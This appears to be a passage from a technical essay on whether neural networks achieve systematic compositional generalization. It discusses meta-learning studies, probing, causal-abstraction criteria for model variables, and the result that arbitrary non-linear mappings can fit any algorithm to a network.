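The most prominent claim that a neural network had met the 1988 challenge came from Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a made-up language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. There are three operations:

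- "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

The operations can combine. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green, because "blicket" produces green red green and "kiki" moves blue in front of it.

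Lake and Baroni showed 14 examples to 25 people and asked them to interpret 10 new instructions. The participants' answers exactly matched the rules 80.7 percent of the time. In a quarter of the errors, participants translated each word into one circle, as if the words for operations also named colours.

The network was a standard transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with only about 1.4 million adjustable weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small generated languages, each with four colour words and three operations, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. For each language, the network received the examples and a new instruction as a single input and had to produce the right circles. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on a language it had not seen, so it had to work out the new words from the examples in its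 input. One colour word appeared in those examples only by itself, and the instruction required the network to combine it with the operations.

Their best run answered all the instructions in the human test correctly when they took its most probable response. When they sampled from its possible responses instead, it was right 82.4 percent of the time, close to the human figure. They had trained this network to make human-like mistakes, at roughly the rates they had observed in people.

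The method also did well on parts of the older benchmarks. On the SCAN test in which "jump" appears only by itself in training, it cut the error rate from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent. On the COGS tests of new words and word combinations, the error rate fell from 6.08 percent to 0.87 percent. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But they reported that the method failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, and acknowledged that it does not automatically handle forms of generalization absent from its training.

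### Small changes that break it

Lake and Baroni trained one version of the network only on rule-following answers and reported that it was perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version by keeping the examples from the human test, generating 100 other instructions of the same general kind, and trying each instruction under every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 of the instructions, under only some assignments for 24, and under none for 25.

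One of the failures is a close relative of an instruction the network had mastered. With English words for the operations, and yellow as the colour that appeared only by itself in the examples, the two instructions are:

- "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which the network handles correctly
- "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", which should give yellow yellow yellow red yellow red

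The network answered the second kind of instruction correctly for only 46 percent of assignments, or 70 percent if a different way of grouping the words is also accepted. Shuffling the order of the examples raised the stricter figure only to 64 percent. Accuracy also depended on which colour the network had to use in a new combination. With the examples in their original order, it was 62 percent for green and 16 percent for yellow. A system that treated colour words as interchangeable parts would not show this difference.

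Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn rules that repeat a colour two to eight times, the range in its training languages, though it got worse towards the top of that range. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once. When a rule fell outside the range, the network could not even copy the answer to an instruction that was already among its examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks on languages without four-fold repetition. These networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though their training languages included smaller and larger numbers of repetitions.

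The failure at four matters most for claims about variables. If the network stored the number of repetitions as one quantity and used the same procedure for every value, it should manage four after learning three and five. Instead, it seems to have learned a separate skill for each number, although only examining its internals could settle this.

Another doubt comes from Woydt and colleagues, who found that in 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network's progress, the combination of operations had already occurred in training under different names. The network could therefore succeed on these languages by recognizing a familiar set of operations and working out the new labels. Even so, it answered only 41 percent of questions correctly in its worst language, where it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". However, Woydt and colleagues seem to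 have tested the version that Lake and Baroni had deliberately taught to make human-like mistakes, so the low score is weaker evidence against the network.

### Are people any better?

A natural defence is that people also fall short of perfect systematicity. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks look comparable to humans when researchers hold both to the same empirical standard. People use shortcuts that depart from the rules, and knowledge of the world distorts both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument is valid. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap in compositional ability, but they consider it "smaller than ever before". Language models can behave unsystematically, however. Griffiths and colleagues concede that changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can make the models respond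 unsafely to dangerous requests.

In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network with meta-learning handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it learned better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together.

Defenders can also attribute the network's errors to performance rather than competence. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that they tested the version meant to model competence. Limited memory can't explain why it failed to repeat a colour once, which is easier than repeating it three times. They also object that the challenge was never to imitate human behaviour.

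This reply is convincing about the network, but the comparison with people is unfinished. Lake and Baroni's participants never saw the 100 instructions or the rules with unusual numbers of repetitions. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to have no trouble with a fourfold repetition after seeing other numbers, which is very plausible, but they didn't test it. People might well make mistakes on some of the longer instructions, but it would be more surprising if they did much worse whenever the new colour was yellow.

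Neither side's main evidence shows how the network represents colours and operations. Vegner and colleagues think researchers need to look inside networks even when the behavioural tests are good. A network that fails a fair test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them in one component while a later component fails to use them.

### When the parts are there but go unused

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, found what looks like a case of parts that go unused. They trained small transformers to predict a number y from a list x of 16 numbers. Six modules, θ1 to θ6, generate the tasks, and each module is a full set of weights for a small network. A task combines two of them:

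W = z1θ1 + z2θ2 + … + z6θ6
y = a · σ(Wx)

The task code z has six numbers, only two of them positive. The function σ and the output weights a are the same in every task. The transformer receives several pairs of x and y from one task, but not z, and must predict y for a new x.

Six modules can form 15 pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues used 12 in training and held out three: modules 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. The transformer did fairly well on the 12 familiar pairs but failed on the new ones. Yet a linear probe fitted only to the familiar pairs could recover z from the transformer's hidden states even for the new pairs.

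*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes how a probe for one variable can score well by tracking another that always occurs with it in the training data, then fail when the two occur separately. New combinations are therefore a serious test of a probe. The probe for z kept working when the modules appeared in new pairs, so the transformer seemed to identify each new task correctly and then fail to carry it out.

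Kobayashi and colleagues next added a hypernetwork to the transformer. The transformer now had to compress each task into a short code, which the hypernetwork turned into the weights of a small network that predicted y. They trained the whole system only on its predictions of y, without giving it z. This version succeeded on the new pairs, though a probe could recover z from both this version and the earlier one.

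Two further tests suggest that only the version with the hypernetwork had learned to use the modules. On tasks that did not come from the six modules, the hypernetwork version failed completely, while the plain transformer had modest success. When both versions were trained on data in which modules 1 to 3 never appeared with modules 4 to 6, the hypernetwork version became much worse at handling new pairs. The plain transformer's performance on new pairs barely changed, because it had little such ability to lose.

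The plain transformer failed because of the solution training found, not because of its architecture. Kobayashi and colleagues show how to set the weights of a simplified transformer by hand so that it does the right computation. It has one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) for each module. Head m computes θm x and multiplies it by zm. The heads' outputs sum to Wx, and the next layer applies σ and a.

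It is less clear that the plain transformer represents z at all. By Harding's criteria, it represents z only if it uses z in its task, and Kobayashi and colleagues did not intervene on z in that model to test this. Their result is therefore strong evidence against inferring systematic behaviour from a successful probe, but it doesn't show that a network can have full representational systematicity and still behave unsystematically.

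Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, come closer to showing that. They also forced transformers to summarize each task in a short code before making a prediction. On most tasks, a probe could recover the true task variables from this code. They then used distributed alignment search to find parts of the code that they could edit to produce the correct predictions for new variable values. The same search failed on ordinary transformers.

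The code still didn't help the networks generalize. When the inputs in the regression tasks spread three times as widely as in training, every model did much worse, and the ordinary transformers held up slightly better. On tasks with new combinations of parts, models with and without the short code did about equally well. The weak point was the step that turned the code into a prediction. When Mittal and colleagues replaced this step with the true formula, most of the tasks they tried this on became easy, even with unfamiliar inputs. (The main exception was a task whose variables were too hard to infer in the first place.)

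This probably explains why a short code helped Kobayashi and colleagues but not Mittal and colleagues. Kobayashi and colleagues' hypernetwork had the same form as the process that generated the tasks, so it already had roughly the right procedure for using the code. For that step, Mittal and colleagues used general-purpose networks, which learned a procedure that worked only near the training data. A researcher can therefore find the right variable, change it successfully, and still be wrong about what the network will do with unusual inputs.

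### Does scale solve the problem?

Some of the same researchers later found that networks without a hypernetwork can do much better with more training tasks and more neurons. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary feedforward networks on a similar family of tasks. The networks learned to handle held-out combinations of modules, even when they had to infer the task from examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. However, every module had to appear often enough in training, and every group of modules had to be combined at least sometimes with modules outside the group.

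Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation based on simplicity. A network that memorizes every combination needs exponentially more capacity as tasks combine more modules. They prove that a network can instead reuse the modules, with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, but they do not prove that ordinary training finds this solution.

They also prove that a network which succeeds on nearly all combinations must receive enough information to identify the parts of each task. For example, if the network is right more than 99 percent of the time, and any two tasks have the same answer on less than 80 percent of inputs, then some decoder can identify the parts at least 90 percent of the time. But such a decoder could simply compare the network's outputs with the correct outputs for every possible task. It would work equally well on a network that had memorized each task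 separately, so even near-perfect behaviour doesn't prove that a network stores reusable parts.

In the experiments, a linear probe could usually recover the parts from the hidden states of networks that succeeded on new combinations. When tasks were given by examples, a linear probe on the input itself had an R² of −0.23, which is worse than always guessing the average (1 is perfect). A probe on the third hidden layer reached 0.90, and the network scored 0.97 on new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker link in four image generators, which were more likely to draw an unusual scene correctly when a probe could recover its elements from their hidden states. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) studies the geometry that success on new combinations requires.

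Even a clean description of the task does not ensure that a network will succeed on new combinations. When Redhardt and colleagues gave networks the task code, those that failed on new combinations had lost that information by their deeper layers. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), a hypernetwork learned 14 transformations from a set of simple visual puzzles. Labels that identified the transformation improved its results on those 14 but worsened its results on new compositions of them.

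In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, how well a probe could recover the parts correlated closely with success on new combinations. Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer, however, failed on new combinations even though a probe could recover the parts. A probe score may therefore be a useful warning sign in one family of networks but not in another.

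## The standard stated exactly

A claim about a model variable is a claim about causes. Martin Davies's 1990 condition of causal systematicity fits such claims. It generalizes his condition on the causes of thought, which grew out of Evans's Generality Constraint. A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern in its input-output transitions if one component inside the system helps cause every transition with that pattern.

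### One cause for many transitions

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies the idea to language models with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network answers "Paris" to several differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower. In one version, a single internal state helps produce all of these answers. In another, the network has memorized a separate link from each prompt to its answer. The two versions behave identically, like the two speakers of the four-sentence language, but changing the shared state alters every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one link alters only one answer.

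Davies can use this to answer an objection Quine raised against Chomsky. Many different sets of grammatical rules fit a speaker's behaviour, so Quine asked how anyone could know that a particular set guides the speaker. Davies can answer that the right set is the one that matches the causal structure inside the speaker. He says a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its internal causal structure matches the rule, even if the rule isn't written down anywhere inside it.

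Davies also required inputs with similar meanings to share a property that causes the same mechanism to process them. He doubted that neural networks could meet this requirement, because their activation patterns for a word vary with context, as in Smolensky's example of coffee. Budding weakens this objection. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in hidden-state space, and this closeness may be enough for the network to process them in the same way. That is plausible, but only an intervention can show that it happens in a given case.

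Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited weights in a middle layer to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases of the original prompt and left unrelated facts unchanged. Both results should follow if the edit changed a cause shared by the model's answers to the different phrasings. An edit that moved every landmark to Rome would not have isolated the cause of the answers about the Eiffel Tower.

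Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because neither result was perfect. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other places worked about as well as editing where Meng's method had located the fact, so the cause may be spread over several layers. The experiment also provides little evidence about new values or combinations, since each edit installed one new answer for one fact.

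Davies's condition has the same limit. Suppose a network stores the first number of a sum in one place and uses it in every sum researchers have tried. The network is causally systematic relative to those sums, regardless of what it would do with a number nobody has tried.

### Information, use and error

The three criteria for representation that Millière and Buckner adopt also apply to a fixed set of cases. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* defines a task D as a finite set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The network produces a hidden state h(s) for each input s. The criteria determine whether these states together represent a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

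The information criterion holds if a probe can predict Z well on inputs that it did not train on. Formally, the states must reduce uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before the hidden state h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average error can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a small error guarantees that the hidden states carry at least a certain amount of information about Z.

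To test for use, a researcher reduces the information about Z in a hidden state, leaves the state otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Both parts of the intervention are difficult. Nobody knows how the later layers read Z, so Harding requires the intervention a to make every successful probe g less certain, as long as g is a plausible stand-in for those layers:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

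Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because one hidden state carries information about many properties. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should prefer "waves" to "wave" because "man" is singular. The same hidden state may also encode that "children" is plural. If an intervention on the number of "man" also changes the number of "children", a change in the verb is hard to interpret.

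The misrepresentation criterion is meant to help explain a model's failures. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent "verb" when the word is a noun.

Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, but allows that language researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that making representation relative to a task reduces generality and explanatory power. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

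The complaint about generality identifies a gap. If D contains only sums of numbers up to 5, a feature can meet all three criteria without anyone knowing what it would do with 8. But misrepresentation is worth keeping, at least for interventions. When a researcher sets a feature to 8 while the input is 2, the feature misrepresents the input, and the researcher then tests whether the rest of the network behaves as if the input were 8.

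What counts as an error also depends on which high-level causal model the researcher prefers. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the same-or-different circuit except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. Compared with that circuit, it seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair. Compared with a more complicated circuit that has the exception built in, the network matches perfectly and makes no error. Calling the mismatch an error therefore means preferring a simpler model that fits slightly less well, perhaps because simpler models tend to predict better.

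### Representation and generalization

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007) that networks have representations because these explain how the networks classify samples they weren't trained on. A new input may not match any training input, but the activity it produces in a hidden layer often falls into the same cluster as activity from old samples. If this happens because the new sample shares a property with the old ones that matters for the task, the cluster represents that property. In NETtalk, for example, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants as a step towards choosing a sound.

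Harding draws on Shea's later work, in which a correlation between a state and a property must hold for a single underlying reason, and generalization is the sign that it does. Harding counts a probe's success on held-out inputs as generalization. This is a fairly weak test, because the held-out inputs belong to the same task D.

Geiger and colleagues take the 2007 paper to imply a stricter requirement, that researchers may say a network represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal role in how the network generalizes. They find this requirement sensible for predicting unseen cases, but don't make it part of the definition of implementing an algorithm. They think a network can implement an algorithm under a contrived mapping that gives researchers full control over known cases but doesn't help them predict new ones. They expect better predictions from patterns that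 are native to how the network works. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as an example, in which locating causal variables helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

Shea's requirement still concerns what a network does with new inputs. A researcher who claims to have found a variable should also be able to say what the network does when somebody sets that variable to a new value.

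### The range condition and the combination condition

Let N be the network, H the high-level causal model, and X and Y two of its variables, with features F_X and F_Y. In causal inference, do(X = x) means setting X to x whatever the input would have made it. To carry this out in the network, the researcher needs an encoding e_X, a rule that says which pattern of activity stands for each value of X. For values in the localization data, the pattern can come from a run of the network. For other values, the rule has to predict it. The simplest rule is a straight line,

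e_X(x) = m + x·v

where m is a starting point and v is the step from one number to the next. If the localization data stop at 5, a researcher can reach 8 by taking three more steps.

The range condition covers every value x that H allows but that is missing from the localization data. For every base input b in those data, it requires that

N(b; F_X ← e_X(x)) = H(b; do(X = x))

The combination condition covers pairs (x, y) in which the localization data include x and include y, but never the two together. For these it requires that

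N(b; F_X ← e_X(x), F_Y ← e_Y(y)) = H(b; do(X = x, Y = y))

The two conditions overlap because a new value of X always forms a new pairing with Y. To test the range condition separately, researchers should hold Y at a value that has worked with every tested value of X. Otherwise they can't tell whether the new value or the new pairing caused a failure.

Both conditions are reconstructions, and none of the authors above states either in this form. The demand that one component do the same job in many transitions comes from Davies, the link to new cases from Shea, and the formal language from Geiger and colleagues. Their account of implementation doesn't entail the range condition, because an interchange intervention can only set a feature to values that real inputs produce.

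Their framework does include part of what the combination condition needs, because it requires interventions on two different variables to give the same result in either order. Features can easily violate this requirement. Suppose F_X and F_Y are overlapping directions, with a dot product w_X·w_Y of 0.6, and both readings start at 0. If a researcher sets the X reading to 4 and then the Y reading to 5, the X reading ends at 5.56, because the second change also moves the hidden state along the X direction. In the opposite order, X ends at 4 and Y at 5.6. The researcher can solve for a hidden state with readings of exactly 4 and 5, but can no longer treat the two variables as separate controls.

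### Three networks that add

Suppose that three networks add two numbers, x and y, each from 1 to 5, and that each network stores x and y in separate features. Researchers test all the pairs except the four in which both numbers exceed 3, which leaves 21. The networks agree on all of these, but they compute different things:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | x + y | min(x, 5) + y | x + y, plus 3 if both exceed 3 |
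| The 21 tested pairs | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| Set x = 8, y = 2 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Set x = 4, y = 5 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Q treats every x above 5 as 5, so it fails the range condition. It meets the combination condition because it adds all four missing pairs correctly. R fails the combination condition, but it adds 8 and 2 correctly. If the researchers had set x to 8 with y at 4, R would have given 15 instead of 12 because of the extra 3, which it also adds to pairs of familiar numbers. The researchers might then have wrongly concluded that R can't handle large values of x.

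All three networks are causally systematic in Davies's sense relative to the tested sums, because the feature for x helps produce each one. All three could also meet Harding's criteria on those sums, and only the new settings distinguish the networks.

When researchers use interchange interventions, they must exclude from the localization data both the four omitted pairs and any swaps that recreate them. For example, copying x from the input (5, 1) into a run on (1, 5) makes the network add 5 and 5, although neither input contains that pair. The 21 remaining inputs give 441 ordered combinations of base and source, and copying x recreates one of the four omitted pairs in 36 of them. If the researchers included all the swaps and looked only at the average, R would fail all 36 and still score 92 percent, while Q would score 100 percent.

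The range condition tests the feature, the encoding and the high-level model together, so a failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. Q gives the wrong answer for 8 because of how it uses x, but P could also appear to fail if the researchers had the wrong encoding. If P stored numbers along a curve, extending a straight line from 5 to 8 would install a pattern that the network doesn't use for 8.

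Researchers can't replace the intervention by typing in an 8 either, because an ordinary run also depends on the layers that read the input. If a network fails on a typed 8 but succeeds when researchers set the feature to 8, the problem is in how it reads the number. If it succeeds on the typed 8 but fails on the intervention, either the proposed encoding is wrong or the network handles 8 by some route that bypasses the feature.

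The researchers could change the high-level model to min(x, 5) + y, just as one can build an exception into the same-or-different circuit. Q meets both conditions relative to that model. This is a legitimate discovery about Q, but the researchers would have to give up their original claim that Q adds whatever number the feature holds.

### Outside which range?

People use "outside the range" in at least three ways, but in both conditions it means outside the range of the localization data. A language model was certainly trained on text containing the number 8, even if researchers located its feature for numbers using only 1 to 5. Setting the feature to 8 therefore tests their claim without requiring the model to process anything unfamiliar.

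A value or combination can also be outside the model's training data, as the three held-out pairs of modules were for Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer. Using one tests what the model has learned as well as the researchers' claim. If the model fails, the feature may still work throughout the range that training covered. As with tests of strong systematicity, researchers can rarely run such tests on large pretrained models, because they don't know what the training data contains.

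Finally, an intervention can create activity that the model never produces by itself. This is different from going beyond the training data. A random forty-digit number has probably never appeared in a model's training text, but the model still produces some activity when a user types it, and researchers can copy that activity. Conversely, if a network receives only whole numbers, setting x to 2.5 may produce a pattern that no input could, even though 2.5 is within the range of familiar values.

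How much Q's failure matters depends on this distinction. Suppose Q has only five input units for x, one for each number from 1 to 5. Then no input can make it represent 8, and the test is outside the range in every sense. Q gives the right answer for every input it can receive, and addition is a perfect causal abstraction of it under Geiger and colleagues' definition for interventions that real inputs can produce. It would be harsh to say that Q has no variable for x. A language model that fails in the same way has a more serious fault, because users can include an 8 in their input.

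Even copied patterns can put the network as a whole into an unfamiliar state. If researchers copy in the pattern for x = 4 while other parts of the hidden state still carry traces of x = 1, the network may fail because of the conflict. Failure is therefore weaker evidence against a claim when no input produces the activity being tested. Success on such activity is still informative, because the claim implies it but a list of memorized cases would not.

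### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

One could read the standard as necessary for trust, so that a claim deserves none unless it meets both conditions. This is easy to defend for unrestricted claims. Someone who says that Q stores x and adds it to y predicts that setting x to 8 and y to 2 will give 10, and that prediction is false. But the standard is too strict as a condition on representing anything at all. Q's feature carries information about x from 1 to 5, Q uses that information, and the feature can be wrong. A claim limited to those values is true and may be all that a researcher needs.

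Read as a sufficient condition, the standard says that meeting both conditions is enough to earn trust. One problem is that researchers can only ever test a sample of values and pairs, and a network that behaves well at 8 may fail at 80. Another is that the conditions concern only what happens after someone sets the feature. A search might find a pattern that controls the output in the right way but that the network never uses to store x in ordinary runs. Harding's information criterion helps to close this gap, so researchers should apply it alongside the two conditions. (A claim that a feature holds a belief, rather than a number, has to meet further standards.)

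The graded reading measures how far a feature meets the conditions. It suits trained networks best, since they rarely match a simple model exactly. A single percentage is not enough, because it depends on which values the researchers choose. Q, for example, is right on half of the values from 1 to 10 but on none from 6 to 10. It is more useful to know that Q is exact up to 5, off by one at 6 and off by three at 8, and that R fails on all four pairs in which both numbers exceed 3. Users can then tell which predictions to rely on.

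Davies, Budding, and Geiger and colleagues differ on how strict the standard should be. Davies treats causal systematicity as necessary for tacit knowledge. Budding also endorses it, but accepts as evidence for it edits that mostly generalize and mostly leave other facts unchanged, which is closer to a graded reading. Geiger and colleagues think that how much an explanation should generalize depends on its purpose, and that researchers almost never want to explain just one fixed set of behaviours in one system at one time.

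## Why a causal match on tested inputs is not enough

Two arguments support testing a variable at new values and in new combinations. The triviality argument is that researchers who can freely choose how a network corresponds to a high-level causal model can make almost any network fit, so the fit is no evidence for the model. The prediction argument is that people want explanations that predict what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and an explanation that fits the tested inputs may not.

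The triviality argument goes like this:

1. Successful interventions are evidence for a variable only if they would probably have failed in a network without that variable.
2. If researchers can use any mapping, the interventions can succeed in nearly any network that solves the task.
3. So success under a freely chosen mapping is no evidence for the variable.
4. Tests on values and combinations that played no part in choosing the mapping remove much of this freedom.
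5. So researchers should require such tests before they trust the claim.

A theorem from 2025 supports step 2. Step 4 is harder to defend.

### From rocks to neural networks

The argument began in the philosophy of mind, where Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped to the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. Suppose a rock passes through the physical states s1, s2, s3 and s4, and a program passes through "on", "off", "off" and "on". By this standard, the rock runs the program if someone labels s1 and s4 "on" and the other two "off", and it runs a different program if someone chooses different labels.

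David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a physical system implements a program only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and the causal relations among those parts mirror the program's rules. The rock fails because its labels describe only one sequence of events, not what would have happened if the rock had started in the "off" state. Interchange interventions test the same kind of hypothetical claim, so causal abstraction might seem to avoid Putnam's and Searle's objections.

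But researchers usually have to redescribe a trained network's activity before they look for parts, as distributed alignment search does with a rotation. Geiger and colleagues use a variant of the same-or-different circuit to show how odd a redescription can get. In this variant, the variable D1 is 1 if the first two objects match, and D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects without ever comparing the last two separately.

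A researcher can still define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. B2 then always has the same value as in the original circuit. To set B1 to 1, the researcher must fix D1 at 1 and replace the rule for D2 with one that compares only the last two objects. If such operations are allowed, the variant matches the original circuit perfectly, though many people would deny that it works the same way.

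### A proof that any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove something much more general. If researchers may use any invertible mapping in each layer, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
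2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that makes the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy assumption 2, ignoring rounding. Assumption 3 can fail when a language model cannot produce some token, though this seems rare in practice.

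The proof constructs the mapping one layer at a time. Ordinary inputs produce only countably many activity patterns, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The mapping can therefore turn each pattern into a list of code numbers, any one of which identifies the whole pattern. Each variable gets one of these numbers, and a table gives the variable's value for every code. This is enough for runs without interventions.

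When a researcher copies one code number from a source run into a base run, the numbers in the list no longer all identify the same pattern. Ordinary runs don't produce such mixed lists, so the mapping can turn each one into any unused pattern of activity. The proof uses a pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so the mapping in effect supplies the answer for each swap. This works for every possible swap because there are uncountably many suitable patterns for each answer and only countably many mixed lists.

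Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

To find out what can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as mappings. They began with a network with three hidden layers of 16 units and the same-or-different task, in which each object was a list of four random numbers. With linear mappings, the score for an algorithm that computes both B1 and B2 dropped substantially in the third layer. Non-linear mappings gave nearly perfect scores in every layer. On a network with random weights, the non-linear mappings still reached more than 80 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

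One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and uses the copy to compute the answer, was much harder to fit. Even non-linear mappings stayed near 50 percent on new swaps. A mapping could reach more than 99 percent on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55 percent when there were 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to store what the proof requires. Geiger and colleagues say the experiments show how difficult contrived mappings are to find, which is a fair description of this algorithm but not of the others.

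The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A typical question introduces Ana and Ben, says that Ben gave something away, and asks who received it. The answer is Ana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet non-linear mappings reached 100 percent on models of every size when their weights were still random.

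These random networks violate assumption 5, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The match must have come mostly from the mappings, which produced activity that made the network output the right name. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect at every stage.

In these tests, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model with names that had not appeared in the training sentences, they could no longer find a mapping that worked for the random network. For the trained network, a non-linear mapping still scored 100 percent, and a linear one did reasonably well. This is the paper's best evidence for step 4 of the triviality argument. It isn't quite a test of the range condition, though, because only the surrounding inputs were new. The variable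 has only two values, and the mapping was trained on both.

### Allowing only linear mappings

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to store the answers themselves. Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this restriction. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear mappings rose with the model's own accuracy during training, though it was sometimes higher than that accuracy.

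They also trained two networks to compute the same function with algorithms that use different intermediate variables. One algorithm computes "(p and q) or (q and r)", and the other computes "q and (p or r)", where p, q and r are each true if a given pair of objects matches. With linear mappings, the algorithm that each network had been trained to use scored perfectly, and the wrong one scored only about 75 and 65 percent. Non-linear mappings fitted both algorithms almost equally well. So the linear restriction identified the right algorithm in a case where the answer was known. The test was rather easy, however, because the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons.

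The restriction to linear mappings can also exclude genuine variables. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. Since every position uses the same directions, no linear subspace holds only the symbol in position three. A researcher who used only linear mappings might wrongly conclude that the networks have no variable for that symbol.

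Other apparent exceptions to linear representation are weaker. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that the board could be read linearly. Language models appear to place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but a feature can have several dimensions and still lie in a linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

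The word "linear" covers two assumptions: that the variable has a linear subspace to itself, and that its values lie along a straight line in that subspace. The days of the week can meet the first assumption without the second, because they can lie on a circle in a plane. Researchers can then turn Monday into Sunday by swapping the whole plane. But if they draw a line from Monday through Tuesday and take six equal steps along it from Monday, the resulting point is almost five times as far from the circle's centre as any real day. The range condition needs an encoding for untested values, and a linear swap that works on familiar values doesn't justify assuming that this encoding is a straight line.

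### A linear swap can also mislead

Linear mappings can also fit when they shouldn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a subspace can change the output as if a variable had changed, even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace to produce the output. The swap does this by activating a "dormant parallel pathway".

Here is a small example. Suppose a network adds x and y, and three of its units have values a, c and d. On every ordinary input, a and c both equal x, while d is 0. The output is c + 2d + y. The network therefore uses c and ignores a, and d would matter if it were ever active. Now suppose a researcher claims that x lies along the direction halfway between a and d, and swaps the activity along that direction:

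| Run | a | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input, x = 2 and y = 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Source input, x = 8 and y = 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Base input after the swap | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The result is 11, which is what 8 + 3 should give. The swap raised d from 0 to 3, which made up for c still being 2. The same happens for every x and y, so the direction meets both the range condition and the combination condition. It also meets Harding's information criterion, because reading along it gives a fixed multiple of x. The claim that the network uses this direction to add x is still false.

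Researchers can find the problem by swapping the parts separately. Copying only a leaves the output at 5, and so does copying only d, which is 0 in both runs. Copying only c changes the output to 11.

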